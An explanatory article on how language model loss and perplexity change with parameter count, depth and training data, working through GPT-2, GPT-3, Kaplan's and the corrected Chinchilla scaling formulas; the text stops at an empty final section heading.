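# How language model perplexity changes with size, depth and training data, and what a smaller model loses

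## What perplexity, model size and depth measure

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation systems run on such models, and since 2019 developers have improved them in large part by making them bigger and training them on more text. But larger models cost more to train and more each time they run. Developers therefore often need to know how much worse a model will predict text and perform tasks if they make it smaller or give it fewer layers, and what it would cost to make up the difference.

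GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, is a convenient test case because its dimensions are public. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) describes four versions, the largest with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer might want that model at half or a tenth of its size, or with 6 layers instead of 48. Published research makes it possible to estimate fairly well how much worse the model would perform in each case, as long as the units are not confused.

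### Loss and perplexity

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A separate program, the tokenizer, keeps most common words whole and splits rarer ones into several tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that did come next.

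Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and average. With the sign flipped, that average is the loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the test text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The test text has to be text the model did not see in training.

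Take a text that begins "Once upon a" and an invented model that gives the next four tokens these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | −ln p (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| time | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| a | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| toaster | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The losses on the four tokens add up to 7.01 nats, an average of 1.75 nats per token. "Toaster" alone accounts for about two thirds of the total. Typically, a few improbable tokens add more to the loss than many predictable ones.

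Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.75, or 5.8. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023), a paper on comparing language models at different computing budgets, interprets it as an effective vocabulary size. A perplexity of 5.8 means the model did as well, on average, as one that spread its probability evenly over 5.8 tokens. An untrained GPT-2 that gave all its tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

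Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity. A rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.1, about 1.105, whether it started at 10 or at 40. A rise of 0.69 nats about doubles it. Some papers report percentage changes in loss and others report them in perplexity, and the two aren't interchangeable. If the loss rises 5%, from 3.00 to 3.15 nats, the perplexity rises 16%.

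### Tokens, words and bytes

The loss formula averages over tokens, and the tokenizer's designers decide what counts as a token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study that much of the later work builds on, gives the size of its training set as 96 gigabytes, 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 1.41 tokens per word and 4.2 bytes per token. An illustrative loss of 3 nats per token on that text converts as follows.

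| Unit | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Perplexity multiplier if the loss rises 0.1 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3.00 | 20 | 1.105 |
| Word | 4.24 | 69 | 1.152 |
| Byte | 0.72 | 2.0 | 1.024 |

Every row describes the same model on the same text. Comparing the 69 with another model's 20 would make one model look far better than the other, even though they perform equally well. GPT-2's published scores mix these units because Radford and colleagues divided the total log-probability by the number of characters, bytes or words, depending on which unit was customary for each test set.

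Two tokenizers can also split the same words differently. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), on comparing models across languages, describes an extreme case in which a model trained on one language is given text in another with an unfamiliar script. Its tokenizer splits the text into single bytes. The number of tokens rises sharply, the loss per token falls, and the perplexity looks good for a language the model has not learned.

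The usual remedy is bits per byte. Bytes belong to the text and not to the tokenizer, so the total cost divided by bytes does not depend on how finely the tokenizer cut. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from an ordinary loss in nats per token:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

For the illustrative model above that is 1.03 bits per byte.

Bits per byte uses the same denominator for every tokenizer, but the score still depends on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over their vocabularies. A fair measure would score these models equally, but bits per byte favoured a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens on English web text, because a tokenizer built from real text captures some of its regularities before the model is trained. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared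 85 trained models with the same 24-layer design and training documents but different tokenizers. Bits per byte on each benchmark's text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score, at −0.30 for a set of school mathematics problems and +0.02 for a test of grammar. Bits per byte is therefore a sound measure of how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text, but a poor way to rank models with different tokenizers by ability.

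This problem mostly doesn't affect the GPT-2 example. A half-size GPT-2 uses the same tokenizer as the original, so their losses per token on the same test text are directly comparable. The problem does arise when an estimate uses a formula fitted to another family of models.

### Layers, width and parameters

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It first looks up each token in the embedding table, which gives a list of m numbers. This list is the token's vector, and m is the model's width. A second small table adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through ℓ layers in sequence, and ℓ is the model's depth. Finally, the model compares the last layer's output vector with the embedding table to score every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

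Each layer has two parts, and nearly all the parameters sit in their matrices:

- Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Three matrices of size m × m turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value flows in. A fourth m × m matrix processes the mixture. Total: 4m² parameters.
- The feed-forward part works on each token separately. One matrix expands the vector from m numbers to 4m, and after a simple non-linear step a second matrix brings it back to m. Total: 8m² parameters.

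That makes 12m² per layer, and for the whole stack

N ≈ 12ℓm²

which is the count Kaplan and colleagues used. It leaves out some minor terms, and the 12 holds only for these standard proportions. For the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, it gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1.47 billion. The embedding and position tables add another 82 million. The sum is within about 1% of the 1,542 million that Radford and colleagues listed.

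Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding tables from the parameter count N because doing so made the relation between size and loss much cleaner. The tables are about 5% of the total in the largest GPT-2, but nearly a third in the smallest, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. Because this share varies with model size, a model that is half the size of another by one count may not be half the size by the other.

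Depth enters the formula once and width twice. Halving the depth halves N, while halving the width quarters it. The three cuts to GPT-2 are therefore less definite than they sound, as these calculated shapes show (widths and layer counts rounded):

| Version | Layers | Width | N, millions | Width ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 | 48 | 1,600 | 1,475 | 33 |
| Half, by dropping layers | 24 | 1,600 | 737 | 67 |
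| Half, same proportions | 38 | 1,270 | 735 | 33 |
| A tenth, same proportions | 22 | 743 | 146 | 34 |
| 6 layers, same width | 6 | 1,600 | 184 | 267 |
| 6 layers, same N | 6 | 4,525 | 1,474 | 754 |

The last column is the aspect ratio, m/ℓ. One of the two six-layer models has an eighth of the original model's parameters, while the other has as many as the original, so anyone reporting the effect of fewer layers also has to state how the width changed.

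N also sets the bill. Running the model on one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training has to run the model and then work backwards through it to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per training token, and for D tokens

C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which adds about 5% to the computation needed to run a model with GPT-2's dimensions. One training pass of a GPT-2-sized model over Kaplan and colleagues' 22.9 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 operations. A model with half the parameters needs half as many operations, or can be trained on twice as much text with the same number.

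### Power laws and the floor

Researchers usually describe the curve of loss against N with a power law, y = a·x^(−α). Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − α log x, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by a given factor therefore changes y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling x lowers y by about 7%, and halving y takes 1,024 times as much x. Exponents for language models are small, so loss changes slowly whether a model is enlarged or shrunk.

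Loss cannot follow such a line down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training would have made the toaster a safe bet. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore added a constant when they fitted models of images, video and mathematics problems:

L(N) = E + A/N^α

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the reducible loss. Henighan and colleagues interpreted E as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. Under that interpretation, the reducible loss estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

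With the constant E included, total loss L curves on logarithmic axes and flattens towards E, while L − E stays straight. Leaving the constant out distorts the fitted exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted six models from Pythia, an open family trained on the same 300 billion tokens, with and without the constant, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two.

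Nobody can measure E directly. Henighan and colleagues could get no meaningful value for language in 2020, because the loss curve bent too little even for the largest models. Barkeshli and colleagues later obtained 1.82 nats per token by refitting published results from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. That figure applies only to one tokenizer and one body of text, and it probably depends on how much preceding text the model can use. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the loss per character on ordinary web text was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, although on poetry it seemed to level off. E is therefore best treated as a fitted constant for a particular set-up.

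It matters most for good models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured many open models on web text from August 2026 and fitted a floor of 0.317 nats per byte. The last two columns below are calculations from the paper's figures.

| Model | Loss, nats per byte | Reducible part | A 5% rise in loss, as a share of the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
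| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0.597 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.395 | 0.078 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.016 | about 100% |

The same 5% increase adds little to the first model's remaining error but doubles the third's. Based on the exponents Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted for each family, it is the increase expected from making a Pythia model 1.5 times smaller or a Qwen model 2.8 times smaller. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain because the plausible range for the floor is 0.260 to 0.334, and with a floor of 0.260 the remaining error would rise by 23% instead of 100%.

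Those last fractions of a nat can still matter, at least in image models. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss had nearly stopped improving with size and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving as the models grew. Language models may well behave the same way, though an image experiment cannot settle it.

### The order of an estimate

The first step in estimating the loss of a smaller GPT-2 is to fix the test text, tokenizer and unit, and to count N the same way for both models. Published losses of models that differ mainly in size then allow a rough estimate, which can be refined using a fitted formula with terms for parameters, training tokens and the floor. Depth needs its own correction because a shallow, wide model and a deep, narrow one can have the same N. The next step is to convert loss to wrong answers on tasks, which adds uncertainty.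 It makes sense to compare the resources needed to train a small model from scratch on more text with those needed to cut down the existing large one only after these steps.

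## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 reported as models grew

The GPT-2 results allow a first rough estimate of how perplexity changes with size, because Radford and colleagues trained all four sizes on the same text and published the scores side by side. A year later, OpenAI followed it with GPT-3, a much larger model trained in eight sizes.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

The training text, WebText, came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (the site's approval score). Radford and colleagues removed duplicates and every Wikipedia article, since many standard tests draw on Wikipedia. This left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. They tested the models "zero-shot", with no further training on the kind of text or task in each test. Selected results follow, with N again excluding the embedding tables.

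| Published size | N, millions | Layers | Width | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | enwik8, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 85 | 12 | 768 | 37.50 | 35.13 | 45.99% | 1.16 |
| 345M | 302 | 24 | 1,024 | 26.37 | 15.60 | 55.48% | 1.01 |
| 762M | 708 | 36 | 1,280 | 22.05 | 10.87 | 60.12% | 0.97 |
| 1,542M | 1,475 | 48 | 1,600 | 17.48 | 8.63 | 63.24% | 0.93 |

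The parameter counts first published for GPT-2 are too low, by 6% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up* uses corrected counts of 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million, and adding the parameters in the embedding and position tables to N reproduces each of them to within 2 million. Later papers use both sets of labels, so a "117M" and a "124M" GPT-2 are the same model.

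WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity is an average over every word. The enwik8 test uses raw Wikipedia pages, including markup, and averages over bytes instead of words. LAMBADA accuracy is the share of passages for which the model correctly predicts the last word, the only word it is tested on. The test's designers chose passages where a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess that word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) puts human accuracy on LAMBADA above 95%.

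Perplexity fell with every increase in size on all the language-modelling tests, but accuracy did not always rise. On a test of filling in missing common nouns in children's books, the 762M model scored 93.45% and the model twice its size scored 93.30%.

### Reading the trend backwards

The smallest GPT-2 has 2.1 times the perplexity of the largest on WikiText-103 and 4.1 times on LAMBADA, which correspond to increases in loss of 0.76 and 1.40 nats. The gap is larger on LAMBADA, probably because it leaves out the many easy words in ordinary text that a small model also predicts well.

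The 2.1-fold rise is in perplexity per word. If WikiText-103 has about 1.41 tokens per word, like the training set Kaplan and colleagues described, perplexity per token rises only 1.7-fold.

If loss follows a power law in N with no floor, the two end points give the exponent. The losses are the logarithms of the perplexities, 3.624 and 2.861 nats per word:

α = ln(3.624 ÷ 2.861) ÷ ln(1,475 ÷ 85) ≈ 0.083

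The exponent is the same whether loss is measured per word or per token, because converting between the two divides both losses by the same number. The exponent does change with how parameters are counted, and is 0.093 using the corrected totals, which include embeddings.

With that exponent, halving N raises the loss by 6% and cutting it to a tenth raises it by 21%. A second method is to interpolate between the two GPT-2 models nearest in size. The calculated WikiText-103 perplexities, against 17.48 for the full model, are:

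| Version of the largest GPT-2 | N, millions | From the end points | From the nearest two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, same proportions | about 737 | 20.7 (up 18%) | 21.8 (up 24%) |
| A tenth, same proportions | about 147 | 31.9 (up 82%) | 32.0 (up 83%) |

The two methods give different results at half size because the four models do not fall on a straight line. The exponents for the three steps, from the smallest model to the largest, are 0.081, 0.066 and 0.106. Chance or the choice of test text probably moved some of these points.

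The test text matters a good deal. The same end-point calculation on the other columns that Radford and colleagues published gives these exponents:

| Test | Exponent |
|---|---|
| One Billion Word | 0.050 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.053 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.055 |
| text8 | 0.062 |
| enwik8 | 0.077 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.083 |
| LAMBADA | 0.176 |

Halving the model's size therefore raises the loss by 3.5% to 13%, depending on what it predicts. Some of this spread probably comes from leaving out the loss floor, which lowers the exponent most where much of the text is unpredictable. The One Billion Word test is an extreme case because its creators shuffled the sentences, destroying the long-range structure that a better model could have used.

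### The limits of four models

Each larger GPT-2 model is both deeper and wider than the one before it. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of layers rose 4-fold and the width 2.1-fold. Since N depends on the square of the width, the two changes contributed almost equally to the 17-fold rise in N.

The table therefore can't be used to predict the perplexity of a 6-layer GPT-2. Based on parameter count alone, the 6-layer version at the original width would have a WikiText-103 perplexity of about 30, and the very wide 6-layer version, with as many parameters as the original, would match the original's perplexity. The second prediction assumes that depth has no effect of its own, and someone removing layers needs to know whether that is true. Finding out requires experiments that vary depth while holding N fixed.

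Radford and colleagues also reported that all four models still underfit WebText, meaning that they could have predicted even their training text better, and that perplexity on held-out text was still improving with more training. They gave the batch size, 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, but not the number of training steps. The table therefore compares the models at one undisclosed stopping point, and longer training could have narrowed or widened the gaps between them. Without the number of steps, GPT-2's results also can't show how loss depends on D, the number of training tokens.

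Radford and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by hand for every model, which makes the comparison fairer than using one rate for all of them. But they report only one model at each size, so there is no way to tell how much of the unevenness from one size to the next is due to chance.

Details of scoring changed the results about as much as model size did. Standard test sets contain artefacts such as detached punctuation, and Radford and colleagues removed as many as they could before scoring. This improved perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, while going from 762M to 1,542M parameters improved it by 4.6 on WikiText-103. On LAMBADA, the largest model at first scored 52.66%, largely because it predicted words that could continue the sentence but not end it. A filter that excluded common function words raised the score to 63.24%, a gain of 10.6 points,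 compared with a difference of 7.8 points between the 345M and 1,542M models in the table. These choices matter more in comparisons between papers than within one table, where all the models are scored the same way.

Overlap between training and test text had a small effect by comparison. When Radford and colleagues excluded every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, the largest model's perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7.

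### Eight sizes of GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They used GPT-2's design, except that in alternate layers each token could draw only on nearby tokens. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, so D is known for GPT-3 but not for GPT-2. The tokens per parameter below are calculated. "Few-shot" means the prompt contained some solved examples.

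| Size | Layers | Width | Tokens per parameter | LAMBADA accuracy, zero-shot | LAMBADA accuracy, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 12 | 768 | 2,400 | 42.7% | 22.0% |
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 857 | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| 760M | 24 | 1,536 | 395 | about 60% | 63.2% |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 231 | 63.6% | 57.0% |
| 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 111 | 67.1% | 78.1% |
| 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 45 | 70.3% | 79.1% |
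| 13B | 40 | 5,140 | 23 | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 1.7 | 76.2% | 86.4% |

Zero-shot accuracy rose with each increase in model size, but few-shot accuracy was lower for the 1.3B model than for the 760M one. Including solved examples in the prompt greatly reduced the smallest model's accuracy and improved the largest model's.

Three of these GPT-3 models have 24 layers and differ mainly in width. From the 350M to the 1.3B version, N rises 4-fold and zero-shot accuracy on LAMBADA rises 9.3 points. GPT-2's accuracy rose 7.8 points over a similar range of sizes while its depth doubled. This suggests that much of the benefit of size does not require more layers, but the evidence is weak because the two families differ in training text and in how their developers scored LAMBADA.

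For the loss itself, Brown and colleagues added six tiny models, with as few as 100,000 parameters, and plotted loss against training computation. The lowest losses followed a power law, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on training methods, quotes as

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same kind of trend earlier in 2020, and GPT-3 continued it over another hundredfold increase in computation with only a slight departure. At GPT-3's roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a loss of about 1.73 nats per token.

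The exponent 0.048 applies to computation (C), while GPT-2's 0.083 applies to the number of parameters (N), so the two can't be compared directly. Halving both the parameters and the training text quarters the computation, which raises the loss by 6.9% under the formula. That is close to the 6% increase that GPT-2's exponent gives for halving the parameters and keeping the same dataset.

Training every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens also distorts the comparison between sizes. The smallest model had 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest had 1.7. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the largest model's ratio as close to what the scaling laws of the time recommended, but later work found that a model that large should have had much more text for its computing budget. The largest model therefore fell further short of its potential than the smaller ones did, so the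 series probably understates how much a fully trained large model would lose if it were made smaller.

Few direct perplexity comparisons exist between GPT-2 and GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues dropped WikiText-103 and the other Wikipedia-based tests, whose text was in GPT-3's training data. They reported Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, where perplexity fell from GPT-2's 35.76 to 20.50. GPT-3 has 118 times as many parameters, so this drop implies an exponent of only 0.035, compared with 0.055 between the smallest and largest GPT-2. The slower improvement could reflect a lower limit on perplexity, too little training text for so large a model, or the different mixture of data.

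On LAMBADA, zero-shot perplexity fell from 8.63 with GPT-2 to 3.00 with GPT-3. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3's perplexity to 1.92 without changing the model, because the examples made it clear that the answer had to be a single word ending the passage.

### What developers published afterwards

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more demanding test of the trend. The company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the fit to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal computer code. But the report gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI withheld the absolute figure, along with the model's size and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety.

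*Logarithmic-time Schedules* read the points off the published graph and fitted them with and without a floor on the loss. Without a floor, the exponent was 0.067 and the fit was visibly imperfect. With a floor of 0.92 bits per word, the exponent was 0.120 and the fit was almost exact. By the second formula, using a tenth of the computation would raise the reducible loss by 32%. The graph can't be used to estimate how much a cut in parameters would raise the loss, because it doesn't show how OpenAI divided the computation between model size and training text.

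Leading developers have continued to withhold these numbers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), reported that training data and training computation were among the things companies disclosed least, and that developers of open models scored above average. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google published the report for its flagship, Gemini 2.5, late. Outsiders can measure the loss of any model whose weights they can download, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did in 2026 for Qwen and DeepSeek models, but they usually cannot tell how much of a difference in loss between models comes from size and how much from data.

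Researchers who wanted cleaner comparisons therefore trained their own series. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints, or snapshots, of each model during training, so anyone can compare two sizes after the same amount of text, not just at the end. This avoids the problem of GPT-2's unknown stopping point.

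Two of the Pythia models have the same depth and width as the two smallest GPT-2 models. Two others both have a width of 2,048 but differ in depth, with 16 and 24 layers, although N is also 50% larger in the deeper one. Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, as Brown and colleagues had, so the small Pythia models were also trained on far more text per parameter than the large ones.

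MosaicML's *GPT-2* page, in the documentation for its training software, lists measured perplexities of 30.9, 26.6 and 24.0 for three small models with 54, 86 and 114 million parameters. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues had predicted 32.5, 27.8 and 24.6, which is 2% to 5% too high.

The most useful recent figures for the GPT-2 example are in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*. The paper gives losses for seven models with a modern design, each trained on about 20 tokens of web text per parameter. With AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting parameters during training, five of the results were:

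| Total parameters | Loss, nats per token | Perplexity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 176M | 3.228 | 25.2 |
| 588M | 2.871 | 17.7 |
| 947M | 2.740 | 15.5 |
| 1.44B | 2.644 | 14.1 |
| 2.47B | 2.536 | 12.6 |

The 176M model has 12 layers and a width of 768, like the smallest GPT-2, and the 1.44B model is close in size to the largest GPT-2. The smaller model's perplexity per token is 1.8 times as high. Excluding the embedding tables from the parameter counts, the scaling exponent between the two is 0.079, close to the 0.083 from WikiText-103 seven years earlier, although here the smaller model also had less training text. By interpolation, a model half the size of the 1.44B one would have about 19% higher perplexity, within the 18% to 24% estimated from GPT-2's results.

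The same paper collected exponents for loss against computation from ten earlier publications. Nearly all were close to 0.05 when the fit had no floor on the loss, even though the publications used different data and designs. The paper's own results fit better as the sum of two power laws, a steep one that matters mainly for small models and a much flatter one. If that holds generally, a line fitted to large models will understate how much worse a small model gets when it is made even smaller.

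Training methods also shift the whole curve of loss against model size. At 1.44B parameters, the best alternative to AdamW that the paper tested lowered the loss from 2.644 to 2.601. By interpolation, an AdamW-trained model would need about 25% more parameters, and proportionally more text, to match it. Comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another can therefore understate or exaggerate how much the smaller size hurts performance.

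## Predicting loss from parameter count and training data

The published results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not enough to separate the effect of fewer parameters from the effect of less text. To separate them, researchers trained hundreds of models, varying parameter count and the amount of text independently, and fitted formulas to the losses. OpenAI published the first widely used set of formulas in 2020, and DeepMind published a different set in 2022. Their predictions of how much loss rises when the parameter count is halved differ moderately for a model the size of the largest GPT-2 and by a factor of four for a model with 70 billion parameters.

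### OpenAI's formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, so a model with the whole dataset went through it nearly six times. When text and training time were plentiful, loss followed a power law in N:

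L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameter count N lowers the loss by 5%. For the largest GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.31 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 10. The constant 8.8 × 10^13 depends on the tokenizer and has no meaning of its own.

To measure the effect of data, the team took a model with the shape of the 762M GPT-2 and trained it on subsets of the text, stopping each run when the loss on test text no longer fell:

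L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Here D is the size of the dataset, which the model may process many times. In most later work, D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, nearly all of them only once.

A joint formula covers both limits, with slightly different constants because the team refitted them together:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

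With unlimited text, the second term vanishes and loss depends only on model size, while with unlimited parameters it depends only on the amount of text. A large model trained on a small dataset overfits, learning peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. In the formula, this penalty depends on N^0.74/D, so a model 8 times larger needs 8^0.74, or about 4.7, times as much text to keep the penalty constant. This is the source of the advice to grow data about 5 times for every 8-fold increase in model size.

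Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that keeping overfitting within the random variation between runs, about 0.02 nats, takes at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. That is roughly 30 billion tokens for the largest GPT-2 and 18 billion for a half-size version. WebText2 had about 22 billion for training, slightly too few for the full-size model but enough for the half-size one. Under the joint formula, halving the model would raise the loss by 0.10 nats on that dataset and by 0.12 with unlimited text. The difference is larger with unlimited text because the larger model gains more from extra data.

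The 5-for-8 rule covers only overfitting. For a developer with a fixed amount of training computation, the same paper instead recommended increasing N as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, and stopping training when the loss is about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. With 100 times the computation, the developer would use 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the tokens.

These two pieces of advice eventually conflict, because the second increases the training text too slowly to satisfy the first. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the conflict would appear near a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, so their formulas had to fail by that point. They speculated that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, although their formulas set no lower limit on loss.

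### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind added a floor to the predicted loss, a minimum that remains however large the model and its training data. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. They used three methods to find the best split of computation between model size and training data. In the first, they trained each size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of computation. In the second, they fixed nine computing budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a U-shaped loss curve with the best size at the bottom. In both, the best parameter count N and token count D grew at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5, where C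 is the amount of computation.

The third method was to fit a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss from limited training on a limited amount of text. N includes the embedding tables.

To test the advice, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, although its larger training set may have included more of the test text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

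But the fitted formula disagreed with the other two methods. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which was trained on only 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 of the runs from a published graph by converting the colour of each dot into a loss, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again.

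| Constant | Original | Corrected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which gave a value so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found the same ratio to be nearly optimal on the Pile, a different collection of text.

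The correction barely changes the predicted effect of shrinking a model while keeping its training text the same. Halving a 1.5-billion-parameter model raises the predicted loss by 0.083 nats with the original constants and 0.085 with the corrected ones. The correction matters more for the predicted value of additional text. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, it lowers the data term from 0.14 to 0.075 nats, so there is about half as much left to gain from training on more text.

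### Why the two studies disagreed about computation

OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73, while DeepMind estimated an exponent of about 0.50. Developers followed OpenAI's estimate for two years and wasted compute on models that were too large for their training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the difference between their results and OpenAI's to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and a run does best when the decline ends as training ends. OpenAI had used one schedule length for all its models and measured losses partway through training. Those losses were higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached, so training on less text looked worse than it was. DeepMind also trained many more large models, and its results showed a slight bend that a study of small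 models could miss. In a direct test with 10^21 operations, a model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to DeepMind's recommended size, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to OpenAI's.

The schedule now looks like a minor cause. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to OpenAI's leaving embedding tables out of its parameter counts. These tables take up a smaller share of larger models, so the count without them grows faster than the total, and an exponent fitted to that count comes out too high. The effect disappears in large models, but OpenAI's were small enough for it to matter a great deal.

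Pearce and Song checked this with a simulation. They used the corrected Chinchilla formula to generate losses for 20 imaginary models in OpenAI's size range, left out the embeddings, and fitted the exponent as OpenAI might have done. The result was 0.78, or 0.74 with the formula's original constants. They also trained five tiny models with up to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Changing from OpenAI's schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, but it should have fallen if DeepMind's explanation were right.

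Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reached a compatible answer in 2024 by repeating OpenAI's experiments at a larger scale. As Pearce and Song summarise that study, the largest cause was again leaving out embeddings, this time from the count of computation. The second was the warm-up, the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI had used the same warm-up length for every model, which was too long for the small ones. The third was incomplete tuning of other training settings.

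The OpenAI and DeepMind results also disagree about how fast loss falls with computation. OpenAI's exponent was 0.057, while the corrected DeepMind data give 0.178. However, OpenAI's exponent describes the total loss, and DeepMind's describes only the part above the floor. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated losses, they got 0.069, which is close to OpenAI's exponent. This kind of power law, a straight line on a log-log plot, described OpenAI's small models well but was a poor guide to the loss of larger ones.

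### Halving the same model under both formulas

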